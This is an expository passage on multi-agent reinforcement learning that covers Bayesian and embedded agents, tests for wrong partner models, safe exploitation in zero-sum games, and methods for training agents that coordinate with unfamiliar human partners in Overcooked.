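If the players don't know the game, being Bayesian is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always shows heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by reacting to the other's habit. But each has a prior that gives high probability to earning nothing forever after if it departs from its own habit, so neither experiments.

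*Thompson sampling* solves this. A player draws a hypothesis at random from its belief, follows the best policy for that hypothesis until little of the discounted reward it planned for remains, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to overcome its prior. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that if all players do this in any computable game, even an unknown one, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one.

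This is consistent with Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem because these players discount later rewards. If a partner makes the ego agent wait far beyond its planning horizon, the final payoff is worth almost nothing to the ego agent, so leaving early is close to optimal.

Reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a high return either. In the prisoner's dilemma example with the small set of strategies, the players may cooperate forever or defect forever, and both outcomes are equilibria. The players also may never learn what would have happened after moves they no longer make.

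Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one by building a growing table of answers. It tests the table by running the programs in it for a limited number of steps, and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. Every answer eventually converges, but there is no way to tell how close it is. The players must also consider every possible program, and the theorem for repeated games guarantees that play will eventually be close to an equilibrium but doesn't give a time limit. All players also have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit this is hard to justify, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

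### Agents that predict themselves

In all these models, the ego agent has beliefs about everything except its own future actions. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which also predict their own actions. An embedded agent's hypotheses describe universes that contain both the agent and its partners, so its own behaviour can be evidence about a partner who resembles it.

This changes how the agent plays against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it believes that, whether it cooperates or defects, its partner will do the same with probability $q$. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$ for defecting, so it should cooperate if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. In standard game theory, defection is the only rational choice in a single round, because the agent's choice does not *cause* its partner's. Evidential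 and causal decision theorists have long disputed which argument is right, and Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side.

The agents start from a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents can have a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same code describes both similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, so the agent doesn't need a separate assumption that others may resemble it.

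They also prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs. Some of these beliefs may never be tested. For example, an agent that always cooperates with its copy may never find out whether the copy would have defected if the agent had. Approaching an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions.

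To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor that can model universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Like the reflective oracle, to which it is an alternative, it is an ideal object that ranges over all computable universes. It also limits how often programs can consult it, so agents that use it can't plan exactly. The convergence proof covers agents whose planning depth grows without limit and whose errors shrink to zero. Real programs plan only to a limited depth, which can prevent convergence even with a grain of truth. For any fixed planning depth, Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs.

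## Detecting a wrong partner model and limiting the loss

A grain of truth is a lot to ask of a designer with a short list of types. Suppose that at the junctions from earlier, the list contains type A, who goes left with probability 0.8, and type B, who goes left with probability 0.3. The real partner goes left half the time, so neither type is right. Each left turn multiplies the odds of B over A by 0.3/0.8, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.7/0.2. The average change in the log-odds per observation is

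$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.136$$

After 50 moves, the odds are typically about 900 to 1 in favour of B, even though B is false. Individual runs vary widely because replacing one right turn with a left divides the odds by about nine. In roughly 16% of runs, A is ahead after 50 moves. Over a long enough run, though, the belief settles on B.

### Confidence without fit

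The belief settles on B because B's forecasts are closer than A's to the partner's true action probabilities. The KL divergence measures this distance as the average log probability that the true distribution gives the partner's actions, minus the average that the type gives them. It is 0.087 per move for B and 0.223 for A, and the difference is the 0.136 above. When a partner's habits are this steady, the belief converges to the type with the smallest divergence, by the law of large numbers.

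The belief would be at least as confident even if the closest type were far from the truth. Suppose the list contained only two types, which go left 90% and 95% of the time. Both describe this partner much worse than B does, yet after 25 left turns and 25 right turns the odds would favour the first type by nearly nine million to one.

Rescaling the belief to sum to one removes the information about how well even the best type fits. That information is easy to recover in this example. A type B partner would go left 25 or more times out of 50 only about 0.2% of the time. Albrecht and colleagues make the general point that beliefs are "no measure of truth".

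### Testing a hypothesis during play

Counting left turns does not always reveal a wrong model. A partner who strictly alternates between left and right goes left as often as one who tosses a coin, and many types change their probabilities at every step. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) notes that the usual methods for criticising a statistical model assume independent and identically distributed data, but a partner who reacts to the ego agent does not produce such data.

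Albrecht and colleagues developed a test that works for any type that returns action probabilities. It examines one hypothesis on its own, without needing an alternative:

1. Calculate a score for how well the partner's actions so far fit the hypothesis.
2. At each step of the real history, draw actions from the hypothesis, so as to build up a set of imaginary action sequences.
3. Score the imaginary sequences in the same way.
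4. Fit a curve to the imaginary scores, and reject the hypothesis if the partner's score is too far from the peak.

The test can combine three scores, because each misses some kinds of error. The first divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the partner's actual action by the highest probability it gave to any action, and averages the result over all steps. This average would be 0.83 for a real type B, but it is 0.71 for the partner who goes left half the time. The second compares the probability of her action with the probabilities of actions drawn from the hypothesis. The third compares how often she took each action with how often the hypothesis predicted she would.

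The imaginary scores are often lopsided early in play, so the test fits a *skew-normal* distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. It rejects the hypothesis if the curve's height at the partner's score is less than 1% of its peak height. Albrecht and colleagues use this ratio as an approximate p-value, but on a symmetrical bell curve the test rejects a correct hypothesis about 0.2% of the time, compared with 1% for an ordinary 1% test.

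They first tested it on partners whose action probabilities were drawn at random for every step. Half of the 1,000 simulated interactions used the correct hypothesis, and the other half used a wrong one. The test was often close to 100% accurate, even with 20 possible actions, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds. The action-frequency score failed when used alone, because over 10,000 steps the average frequencies of any two such partners become almost the same.

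When partners adapted to the ego agent, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. The test only uses data from situations that the ego agent happens to create, so it can't detect errors about how the partner would behave in others. Accuracy improved significantly when the ego agent chose its actions at random, which sacrifices reward. Even then, accuracy remained fairly low for partners controlled by small neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically.

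These accuracy figures are averages over time steps. A designer who runs the test after every move and discards a hypothesis at the first rejection is more likely to discard a correct one than the figures indicate, so it makes sense to require several rejections in a row. The designer can test a single type, or test the whole belief by treating the weighted average of the types' forecasts as one hypothesis. If the test keeps rejecting this combined hypothesis, the ego agent can look for new types or switch to a default plan.

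### When a wrong list does no harm

A false model is not always worth replacing. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between L and R, and the ego agent completes its task by choosing the same action as the partner in the same step. The ego agent's list of possible partner types contains one that always plays R and another that repeats L, R, R. Both types predict the wrong action about half the time, but the ego agent still finishes by the second step, because by then its best guess is R and the partner plays R.

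Now suppose the list contains only a type who plays R, L, R, L. The ego agent expects to succeed every time, but it always chooses the opposite of what its partner does and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list *critical* because it can trap the ego agent in a part of the task where it keeps choosing actions it believes will work, even though others are needed. One remedy is to include a type that learns the partner's behaviour from her actions. If that type is guaranteed to learn correctly, the list eventually stops being critical.

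For a more exact answer, they compare two versions of the ego agent with the same real partner. One always knows her current and future types, and the other uses its beliefs and the hypothesised types. The two versions are related by a *probabilistic bisimulation* if we can sort the states of the task into groups so that

- the starting state is in the same group for both versions,
- no group mixes finished states with unfinished ones, and
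- from any two states in the same group, the two versions have the same probability of moving to each group.

If such a grouping exists, both versions have the same probability of finishing within any given number of steps, because they move between the groups in the same way. Suppose, for example, that the ego agent has to meet its partner in a room with two entrances. It may be wrong about which entrance she will use, but if it goes straight to the room either way, the mistake does not affect when they meet.

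Standard model-checking programs can search for such a grouping efficiently, but they need the partner's true behaviour as an input. The result is therefore most useful before deployment, for example to check whether a list of three types is good enough for 20 partners whose programs are known. It also assumes that the only payoff is 1 for finishing the task, so it doesn't cover tasks where mistakes, such as drilling a screw too early, lower the payoff.

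### Limiting the loss in zero-sum games

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The ego agent's natural default is then the *maximin* strategy, which earns the most in the worst case. The amount it guarantees is the *value* of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the maximin strategy plays each action a third of the time and the value is 0.

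Suppose the ego agent believes that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Paper then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. If the ego agent plays paper in 20% of rounds and the maximin strategy in the rest, it gains an average of 0.05 per round. If the belief is wrong and the opponent always plays scissors, it loses an average of 0.20 per round. This mix therefore does better on average than always using the maximin strategy only if the model has more than an 80% chance of being right, assuming that the opponent always plays scissors when the model is wrong.

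The ego agent can do better at the same risk by taking the extra 20 percentage points for paper entirely from scissors. It then plays paper 53% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 13%. This strategy gains an average of 0.10 a round if the model is right and still loses at most 0.20 a round on average if it is wrong. A strategy is called *$\epsilon$-safe* if its worst case is no more than $\epsilon$ below the value of the game, and this one is the best 0.20-safe response to the model.

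*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes the *restricted Nash response* because computing the best $\epsilon$-safe response directly is infeasible even in moderately large games. The method solves for the equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play whatever hurts the ego agent most. The paper proves that, for any $p$ above zero, the ego agent's equilibrium strategy earns the most against the model among all strategies that are at least as safe.

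In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution depends on $p$ as follows.

| Value of $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

At exactly 2/3, any blend of the first two strategies is a solution, including the 0.20-safe blend above. Moving from the last row to the middle row gives up a third of the gain but removes two thirds of the risk.

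Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They modelled seven poker programs and computed an ordinary best response and a restricted Nash response to each, with $p$ set so that the worst-case loss in their simplified version of the game was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows results for four of the programs in the same unit. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

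| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted Nash response against it | Best response against all eight programs | Restricted Nash response against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| A60 | 2170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |

The eighth program, a near-equilibrium player that did not model its opponents, averaged 56. The best responses were very brittle. The near-equilibrium player beat the weak program A60 by 93, but every best response computed for a different program lost to A60. The restricted responses gave up most of the profit from A60 and A80 but did far better against all the other programs.

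The models in these experiments typically came from five million observed hands, though one million could be enough for a reasonable response. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) adapted the approach to perform well with very limited data. More data do not always solve the problem. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) finds that existing methods can fail to model even an opponent who never changes strategy.

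### Exploiting without risking the guarantee

A stricter approach allows no expected loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes *safe exploitation* as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while earning at least the value of the game in expectation. This rules out exploitation in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because the maximin strategy earns zero on average against every opponent and so never builds up an expected profit that the ego agent could risk. The ego agent can't safely risk winnings from a few lucky rounds either, because an opponent who switched to scissors after each lucky run would make the ego agent's total negative on average.

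Exploitation becomes possible if the opponent can make outright mistakes. Suppose she can also forfeit a round, which gives the ego agent a point whatever it plays. After one forfeit, the ego agent can take the 0.20 gamble for five rounds without its expected total falling below zero.

This accounting requires a known equilibrium, but only approximate equilibria are known for large games such as no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore extend safe exploitation to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) instead argues that the traditional standard is too strict for such games, since even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone will have weaknesses. Its alternative, *adaptation safety*, requires only that adapting to the opponent doesn't make the strategy more exploitable.

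The ego agent can also accept a small probability of falling below the guarantee. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* replaces the single model with a set of strategies that very probably contains the true one, and the set shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the example, playing more paper helps if the opponent plays rock more often than scissors. If she plays rock half the time, it takes about 45 rounds before the observed difference between her rock and scissors frequencies is typically two standard deviations above zero. Until then, the ego agent should stay close to the maximin strategy. This calculation assumes that her strategy is fixed. An opponent who adapts could play rock for 45 rounds to draw the ego agent into playing paper, then switch to scissors.

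### Letting results decide

*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (2022) presents GSCU, which learns embeddings of opponents' policies before play and trains a single "greedy" policy to respond to an opponent given its embedding. During play, GSCU keeps a belief over the current opponent's embedding. In each episode, it uses either the greedy policy or a fixed conservative fallback.

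GSCU uses an *adversarial bandit* algorithm to choose between a greedy policy, which exploits the opponent model, and a conservative one. The algorithm favours whichever policy has earned more, without assuming that payoffs follow a stable pattern. If the opponent model is wrong and the greedy policy loses as a result, the algorithm shifts towards the conservative policy, even if GSCU is confident in the model. GSCU would lack this protection if it exploited its opponent whenever it was confident, as its name suggests it does.

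The researchers prove a better regret bound for GSCU than for always using either policy. Like all such bounds, it guarantees little in short encounters. For Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, the bound with two options and payoffs between 0 and 1 is about 0.31 per episode over 100 episodes and 0.03 over 10,000. GSCU also doesn't protect the ego agent in the episodes where it tries the greedy policy, so *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* lists it among the methods that exploit opponents robustly but don't ensure safety.

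An agent can also do without an opponent model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) gives an algorithm that moves between the maximin strategy and no-regret learning, using only the payoffs of the ego agent's own actions. Its guarantee requires a maximin strategy that gives every action positive probability, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Erratic partners

Sometimes a partner departs from the model only because she makes random mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces UAOM, a method designed for such partners. Like LIAM, it trains an encoder to reconstruct, from the ego agent's own observations, what the partner sees and does. UAOM does this with two decoders, one predicting exact values and the other a probability distribution, so the embedding can capture both the general pattern of her behaviour and how random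 it is. A second encoder learns to predict the ego agent's next observation and reward, which also depend on the partner.

Yang and colleagues tested UAOM in a communication game, level-based foraging and a chase, with partners that chose their actions by softmax. At the noisiest setting, the partners chose an unexpected action 60% of the time. UAOM earned more reward than LIAM and three other baselines, and its lead was larger with noisier partners. Removing either decoder lowered its performance. UAOM also did better in three Overcooked kitchens, though the human partners there were simulated by programs trained on recordings of people.

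This is useful because people make random mistakes, but it addresses only one kind of wrong model. UAOM has no test for whether the partner resembles those it was trained with, and no safe policy to use if she doesn't. If a partner consistently follows an unfamiliar plan, a better model of noise won't reveal what she is doing.

### Why the fallback is weak in cooperation

The maximin strategy is a good default in rock-paper-scissors because no strategy can guarantee more than zero, and two expert players would average zero anyway. In a cooperative game, the worst case is a teammate who does everything she can to make the team fail. Planning for her usually means giving up most of the reward the team could get.

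In the lever game, choosing almost uniformly at random gives the best guaranteed expected payoff, but this is only about 0.10, whereas two players who both choose the tenth lever earn 0.9. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither player can deliver a dish alone, so a teammate who stands still keeps the score at zero whatever the ego agent does. Every policy therefore has the same worst case, and the maximin rule does not favour any of them.

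Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* extends the trade-off to games that are not zero-sum. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a safety margin, which the designer sets to control how much the agent risks. But no method can guarantee more than the worst-case value, so the safety margin offers little protection when that value is near zero.

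False alarms also lose more reward in cooperation. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an ego agent that wrongly rejects its model gives up at most 0.25 a round. In the lever game, an ego agent that correctly expects its partner to pull a particular lever worth 1 but switches to the maximin strategy gives up 0.90. A designer should therefore require stronger evidence before the ego agent abandons a teammate model, unless it has a better fallback than maximin.

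If the partner can answer, asking her is often the best option. Nudging into a driver's lane can only help the car choose among the driving styles on its list, whereas an open question can produce an answer the designer never thought of. The worker who wants drilling to start after two screws could say so. But if the robot offered her only "now" or "after all three", the question would leave out her preference, just as the robot's list does.

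Waiting can make sense when delay does little harm, as in the drilling task. A robot that trusts neither model of the worker can wait and collect more evidence. This doesn't work if the partner is also waiting, as in the crowd of cautious agents, or if delay is dangerous.

The ego agent can also let its partner decide. For example, a robot that can't predict which way its user wants to turn a table can follow her lead. It then needs no model of her preference, but it loses the benefit of anything only it knows, such as which direction gives its sensor a clear view of the door.

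A convention, such as keeping to one side of a corridor, lets both agents act without inferring anything about each other, but it works only if both follow it. In the lever game, for example, an agent that pulls the tenth lever earns nothing if its partner learned by self-play to pull another one. Relying on a convention therefore means assuming that the partner shares it, and the partner's actions can show that this assumption is wrong.

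## Choosing partners for training and for testing

An agent that trains with copies of itself picks up conventions that nobody chose, and during training it never meets a partner who doesn't share them. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) measured how well such an agent plays with people. They built the simplified version of Overcooked that most later studies use, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup and serve it for 20 points. Most of the five kitchens pose a particular coordination problem, such as a narrow ring where the cooks get in each other's way.

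For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between two people, split the recordings in half, and trained a network to imitate the players in each half. They used one imitator as a training partner and kept the other, the *human proxy*, for testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even the first imitator's score with the same partner. An agent trained with the first imitator did much better. The proxy's weak play doesn't fully explain the self-play agents' poor scores, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored far higher.

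Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. The effect was weaker than in simulation, probably because people learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt to them. The analysis leaves out 41 games, including many in which people tested the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06).

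In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they expected traffic to flow one way and kept colliding with the person until she gave way. Self-play works better in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes help the ego agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent that expects perfect play plans for 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, it plans for 8 points and gets 1 when its partner errs.

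### What the population leaves out

Training with more partners helps only if they differ in ways that matter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Agents trained to maximise reward all make onion soup, so even a large population of them includes no partners that make tomato soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an ego agent trained with that population spoils her plan.

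A better encoder would not have prevented this, because the training partners did not differ in their preference for tomatoes, and a network can learn to recognise only the differences that appear among its training partners. The designer therefore has to decide which differences to include, or find a procedure that produces them.

### Partners of different skill

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used ordinary self-play to produce partners with different conventions and skill levels, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end, which gave 96 partners, from beginners to experts, without extra training. The ego agent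 then trained with all of them while they stayed fixed, so it had to adapt to them.

The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of held-out partner.

| Test partner | All saved versions | Final versions only | Final versions only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

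Including beginners more than doubled the score with the human proxy. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks helped only when beginners were left out. One likely reason beginners help is that people often stand still in this game. Expert self-play agents rarely do, so an ego agent trained only with experts gets little practice walking around a stationary partner.

In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher on average than self-play, a jointly trained population and an agent trained with a model that imitates people. Participants also preferred it to all three. The imitation model had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so this result may be weaker evidence against Carroll and colleagues' case for human data than it seems.

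### Partners who use different strategies

Training agents from different random starting points doesn't guarantee that they learn different conventions. *Maximum Entropy Population* (MEP) training therefore rewards a population for varied actions. But two agents can act differently without requiring different responses from a partner, for example if one takes a slightly longer path to the same pot. Another approach trains agents to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, which pushes them towards incompatible conventions. However, an agent can also lower the joint score by recognising an unfamiliar partner and deliberately playing badly.

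CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), discourages this with *mixed play*. Two agents with different conventions play together up to a random moment, and then one of them continues with a copy of itself. It has to do well from there, so leaving the kitchen in a bad state before the switch would hurt its own results. In a study with 25 people in the ring kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

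In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how differently the members of such populations act in the same situations. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the average difference was 0.43 for CoMeDi, 0.34 for MEP and 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play. These averages don't rule out near-duplicates. In one kitchen, two members of the MEP population differed by only 0.005.

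### Generated partners

GAMMA, one of the methods compared with TALENTS earlier, generates any number of training partners from a limited set. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a variational autoencoder on recorded games. As in TALENTS, they used its decoder as the partner, with a new embedding for each training game. Embeddings between those of known partners produce intermediate styles of play.

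Eighty people played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent. In a new kitchen with two kinds of soup, an agent trained directly with the MEP population scored 64, and one trained with partners generated from that population scored 88. The researchers also fine-tuned the autoencoder on a small set of human games and sampled embeddings near the human average. This version did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier methods by 43% and 60%. In the harder kitchen, the best earlier method was Carroll and colleagues' approach of training with an imitator, so human data may matter more as the number of possible strategies grows.

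The decoder can't produce strategies that are absent from the recordings. In the two-soup kitchen, CoMeDi found no strategies that used tomatoes, and neither did the version of GAMMA trained on CoMeDi's partners. Training with generated partners isn't always better either, since GAMMA did worse than a plain best response in two of the four kitchens in the TALENTS tests.

### Partners that expose weaknesses

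All these methods build the population before the ego agent starts to learn, so they can't find out which partners give it trouble. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, alternate between the two jobs. They measure the ego agent's weakness with a partner by its *cooperative regret*:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi_e,\pi_p) = V(\pi_p, \mathrm{BR}(\pi_p)) - V(\pi_p, \pi_e)$$

where $V$ is the team's return, $\pi_e$ and $\pi_p$ are the policies of the ego agent and its partner, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p)$ is the best response to the partner. Each round trains a new partner to make this regret large, adds it to a growing collection, and trains the ego agent with partners drawn evenly from the collection.

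Suppose a partner scores 10 with its best response but only 4 with the ego agent. The regret is 6, so the ego agent has something to learn. A partner that never does anything useful scores 0 with everyone, so its regret is 0 and the search does not select it. But a partner that cooks well in the situations its best response leads to and sabotages the game in all others would score 10 with its best response and 0 with the ego agent. Its regret of 10 is the highest of the three, but it teaches the ego agent very little.

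ROTATE therefore measures regret from states visited during play with the ego agent as well as with the best response, and adds a reward for what the partner could still earn from those states with its best response. If the weights on this reward add up to $\Lambda$, a partner that maximises the full objective satisfies

$$\text{average best-response return} \;\ge\; \frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2}\,R_{\min}$$

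The left-hand side averages over states from both kinds of play. $R_{\max}$ is the highest average return that any partner could achieve with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest that any partner could achieve with the ego agent. The guarantee is halfway from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$ when $\Lambda = 2$, and three quarters of the way when $\Lambda = 6$. The bound assumes perfect optimisation, which training only approximates.

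In a small five-round game, both players earn 1 each round if they both choose H or both choose T. If either chooses S, they lose 1 and the game ends. Partners trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game nearly always chose S in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while partners trained with ROTATE's objective almost never did.

ROTATE had the highest average return in foraging and in all but one of the five original kitchens, the exception being a kitchen where each cook can do the whole job alone. Moderate weights on competence gave better results with unfamiliar partners than high weights did, so the most helpful partners are evidently not the best to train with. Even unlimited training can't always bring regret to zero. If two agents must pick different objects at the same moment, and some partners always take the first object while others always take the second,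 any policy will fail with some of them.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another possible explanation for their results, that the imitator simply took the ego agent into a wider range of situations and its resemblance to people didn't matter. They thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses this idea. The agent trains only with copies of itself, but in many different automatically generated kitchens. Memorising a route is of little use across so many layouts, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. It cooperated successfully with people and with agents trained by other methods, including in kitchens it had never seen.

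*OvercookedV2* argues that agents fail in the original five kitchens largely because self-play visits too few situations. Its evidence is that independently trained agents cooperate well there once their training includes the states that strangers might bring about. A high score in these kitchens may therefore reflect broad experience rather than inference about the partner. The new benchmark adds hidden information and chance events, and in its tests broad experience was no longer enough for agents to cooperate well.

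Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety in a method called CECP. They trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens and saved each at three stages of training. They then trained the ego agent with all 18 saved versions, again across many kitchens. The ego agent also learned to predict the next state, which depends partly on what its partner does.

The first experiment used a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to new positions. Cross-environment self-play handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Training in varied environments alone evidently doesn't prevent agents from forming private conventions.

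In Overcooked, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and cross-environment self-play. The first three had trained in the test kitchen, but CECP had not. People also rated CECP as more adaptive and less frustrating. Its training partners were no more varied than those of the other methods, with an average difference of 0.30 on the scale above. The study did not include GAMMA, TALENTS or ROTATE, so it does not show which current method is best.

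CECP also illustrates how training partners affect what an agent can recognise. A linear classifier could tell from the agent's memory whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and became more accurate as the game went on. The same classifier did not succeed with the cross-environment self-play agent, which had not trained with a mix of beginners and experts. Only one of the two agents learned to predict the next state, however, so the partners may not be the only cause of the difference.

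CECP seems to use this information. In one situation, a pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it tends to fill the other pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

### A test procedure

A good score with unfamiliar partners can come from broad experience, strong individual play or successful inference. The following tests help to separate these.

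1. **Use held-out partners made by a different method.** New random seeds of the same method test very little. Wang and colleagues used 9 to 13 partners per task from three sources: self-play, a diversity method and hand-written programs. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with the self-play partners, which resembled its own training population.
2. **Compare with an agent that has no partner model.** It should have the same training partners, network size, amount of training and access to past observations.
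3. **Compare with an agent that knows the partner's type.** The share of this agent's return that the ego agent earns is more informative than the raw score. If a slow partner can earn at most 60 and a fast one 200, scores of 54 and 150 mean that the ego agent does better with the slow one.
4. **Blank out the inferred intent.** If performance doesn't change, the ego agent is not using the inference during play.
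5. **Switch the partner midway.** The useful comparison is with a fresh copy of the ego agent that meets the second partner without any history. If the fresh copy does better, old evidence is getting in the way.
6. **Test with people.** Each person should play with every agent in random order and rate it. The report of the study should say which games it excluded and how that affected the result.

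*ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit from 2024, automates parts of the first and third steps. It trains candidate partners to prefer particular behaviours, keeps a set whose best responses vary, and scores the ego agent by how close it comes to those responses. The upper limit is an estimate because it relies on a trained best response, and Wang and colleagues raised theirs whenever another agent exceeded it. Even a perfect ego agent may fall short of this limit, because it has to spend time finding out information that the informed agent starts with.

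Human proxies are easier to test with than people, but they can mislead. Liang and colleagues did not use one to judge agents trained with an imitator, because such agents can exploit imitators' habits without being any better with people. Scores with people can also mislead, because a person can hide an agent's faults by doing the work herself. Asking people to rate the agents can reveal differences that scores miss. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered similar numbers of soups with two of the agents but clearly preferred one of them.

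Measuring prediction accuracy can't replace these tests. TransAM already showed that a model can lose much of its accuracy with almost no loss of reward. Carroll and colleagues found that a reasonable model can also do harm. When they gave a planner the imitator as its model of the human proxy, small differences between the imitator and the proxy left the planner and the proxy stuck in loops, often for the rest of the game. Zhang and colleagues report that CECP predicts people's movements better than chance, and that teams score higher when it predicts well. But skilled players may be easier to predict, so the correlation does not show that prediction raises the score.

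### Separating a training benefit from an inference benefit

The fourth test can reveal that a partner model helps for an unexpected reason. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studies two agents that compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each sees only a few cells around itself and can't see through walls. An item is worth 1 point, which the agents split equally if they arrive together. By symmetry, two equally good agents each collect half the food, which is 3.5 items on a sparse map and 2.5 on a dense one.

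The ego agent's opponent model takes up to 50 past observations and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. To label the training data, the researchers looked back at each game and treated the next food the opponent reached as its goal. The network that chooses moves receives the heatmap as an extra layer in its input. The researchers had to train the opponent model in advance, because otherwise the early heatmaps were noise and the move-choosing network permanently learned to ignore them. The baseline is the same agent without the heatmap.

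Both agents trained against an opponent that heads for the nearest food unless it estimates that the ego agent is closer. The tests added a second forager, which picks a food item at random and keeps it as its target, and a tracker, which sees the whole map and heads for the food nearest the ego agent if it can get there first.

The researchers also varied how the agents learned. With *one-step* training, each update uses only the next reward and an estimate of the rest, so an agent is slow to connect a move with food it reaches much later. *Three-step* training uses the next three rewards. The table gives the ego agent's average lead, in items of food, over the baseline on the sparse map. "Blanked" means the researchers set the heatmap to zero during the test.

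| Opponent | Sight (cells) | Three-step | Three-step, blanked | One-step | One-step, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Training opponent | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Second forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Second forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

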